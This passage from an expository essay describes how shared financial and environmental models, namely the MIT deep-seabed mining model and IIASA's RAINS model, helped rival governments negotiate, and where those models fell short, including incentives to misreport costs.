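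The model had other features that probably helped rivals accept it. Doelling reports that the group developed more than 75% of the cost estimates independently of the four main mining consortia, although representatives of the consortia, banks, other technical schools and government agencies reviewed earlier drafts. The model also made nearly 200 assumptions explicit, and users could change almost all of them. A delegate who doubted the assumed price of nickel could enter another price and see how the return changed. Lowering the price by 25% reduced the return by more than 5 percentage points, while most of the other changes the group tested moved it by less than 1.1 points.

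Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the negotiating group on finance, reported that the experts could not have continued without an agreed set of assumptions. LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide that retells the account in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, says that India had demanded that companies pay a fee for mining rights and the United States had refused, but both sides moved after reviewing the model. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, argues that a model which appears independent lets negotiators leave an entrenched position because the analysis has convinced them, rather than conceding to an opponent. *Getting to Yes* draws on the work of Sebenius, who was a colleague of its authors and had served on the American delegation, so these two accounts aren't independent.

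### What the model left to the negotiators

The seabed model covered engineering, costs, taxes and returns. It did not include what any government or company wanted, such as the annual return that a company requires before it will invest. Doelling's figures show how much the value of the mine depends on that required return.

| Return the company requires | Value of the mine to the company, in millions |
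|---|---|
| 8% | $349 |
| 12% | $145 |
| 16% | $36 |
| 20% | −$24 |

Ignoring tax, a company that requires a 12% return could pay a fee of up to $145 million at the start and still invest. One that requires 16% could pay only $36 million, and one that requires 20% would not invest even without a fee. Two delegations could therefore agree on every cost and price in the model and still disagree about what companies could afford. A company that requires 12% would gain by claiming it requires 16%. The delegations could not use the shared model to detect this lie, because the required return is a company's preference, not a fact about mining.

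The model could still help the parties find better deals. Suppose a company requires a return of 16% a year, while the authority that collects the payments discounts future income at 8%. A fee of $36 million at the start would take the company's entire gain. A payment of about $161 million ten years later would cost the company the same in present value but be worth about $74 million to the authority today. Both sides could gain if the company paid later and they shared the difference. This example is a deduction from Doelling's figures and ignores the risk that the mine fails before the payment is due. Sebenius lists this kind of trade, which exploits the parties' differences, among the ways models can help.

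Agreement about the finances didn't settle the larger dispute over who should control the seabed. The United States voted against the finished convention in 1982, largely because of its rules on seabed mining. In 1994, before anyone had mined the nodules commercially, governments adopted a further agreement that set aside most of the detailed payment terms. The terms the model had helped produce were therefore never applied to a working mine. Sebenius compares four negotiations that used models and concludes that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash.

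### Air pollution in Europe

European governments used a shared model to negotiate more directly over how much each country would cut its sulphur emissions. Sulphur from one country's power stations falls as acid rain on others, so each government would like its neighbours to make most of the cuts. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, built a model called RAINS that linked emissions, the cost of reducing them, their movement through the air and the damage they do. Scientific bodies from the United States and the Soviet Union had helped found IIASA in 1972, which gave it some claim to neutrality during the Cold War.

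Negotiators could give RAINS an environmental target, and it would calculate the cheapest set of national emission cuts to meet it. For the sulphur protocol of 1994, they began with a scenario that would close 60% of the gap between the acid falling on European ecosystems in 1990 and the amount those ecosystems could tolerate. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 extended the approach to four pollutants and several kinds of damage at once.

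Governments supplied much of the information about their own emissions, energy plans and ecosystems, and they had reasons to distort it. Suppose two countries must together cut emissions by 100,000 tonnes, and the cost of each further tonne rises in proportion to the tonnes already cut. If the countries have the same costs, the cheapest plan is for each to cut 50,000 tonnes. If one reports twice its true costs, the model assigns it about 33,000 tonnes and the other 67,000. The false report reduces the first country's costs by more than half and raises the total cost by 11%. RAINS limited this kind of misreporting by using common figures for the cost of each technology, adjusted for national conditions. The scientists who calculated how pollution crosses borders also worked in an international monitoring programme rather than for a single government.

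RAINS represented costs and physical effects but not how much each government valued its forests or its neighbours' lakes. Governments still had to choose the target and decide who would pay. The model scenario that guided the talks assigned each government a cut, so the others had a common figure for judging its offer. In both protocols, several governments accepted smaller cuts than they had been assigned.

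The seabed and air-pollution talks resemble the procedure that Clifton proposes for artificial agents, since the parties agreed on much of the model before they settled the terms. But they are weak evidence that rivals will generally agree to share a model. Both are well known because negotiators used the model and then reached agreement, and talks in which one side rejected a model at the start are less likely to have left a record. Nobody knows how the same talks would have gone without a model, either. Sulphur emissions were already falling in much of Europe by the early 1990s, so governments might have promised many of the same cuts anyway.

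### A contested successor

The International Seabed Authority, which the law of the sea convention created, has had a less smooth experience with models while negotiating new payment terms for mining companies. The Authority commissioned another financial model from MIT in 2018. According to MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022), the work examined how different payment systems would affect the Authority's income and the companies that mine the nodules. DSM Observer's *The Five Most Talked about Moments from the ISA Council Meeting* (2019) lists the model first among the subjects that dominated discussion at that year's meeting of member states.

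This time, outsiders disputed an important input. *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (Thaler, 2024) calls some of the model's prices, particularly for manganese, puzzling. The standard case in the 1978 model avoided this problem by assuming that companies would sell no manganese. The nodules in that case contained about 18 times as much manganese as nickel by weight, so once a model includes income from manganese, even a modest error in the manganese price can change how much the companies appear able to pay.

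The negotiations have continued for years with the model available. In late 2023, a working group was still discussing the model, along with royalties and measures to equalise what companies pay, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2023). In March 2026, delegates considering the payment rules watched a presentation of a different model, which an intergovernmental forum on mining had developed using data from recent technical reports on nodule projects (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

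The new source of data replaces one set of incentives with another. Mining companies usually commission such reports, partly to attract investors, so they have a reason to make a project look profitable. When the same companies negotiate over royalties, they have a reason to make it look less profitable. Delegates who know why a report was written can at least guess the direction of its bias, but they can't tell from the model how large the bias is.
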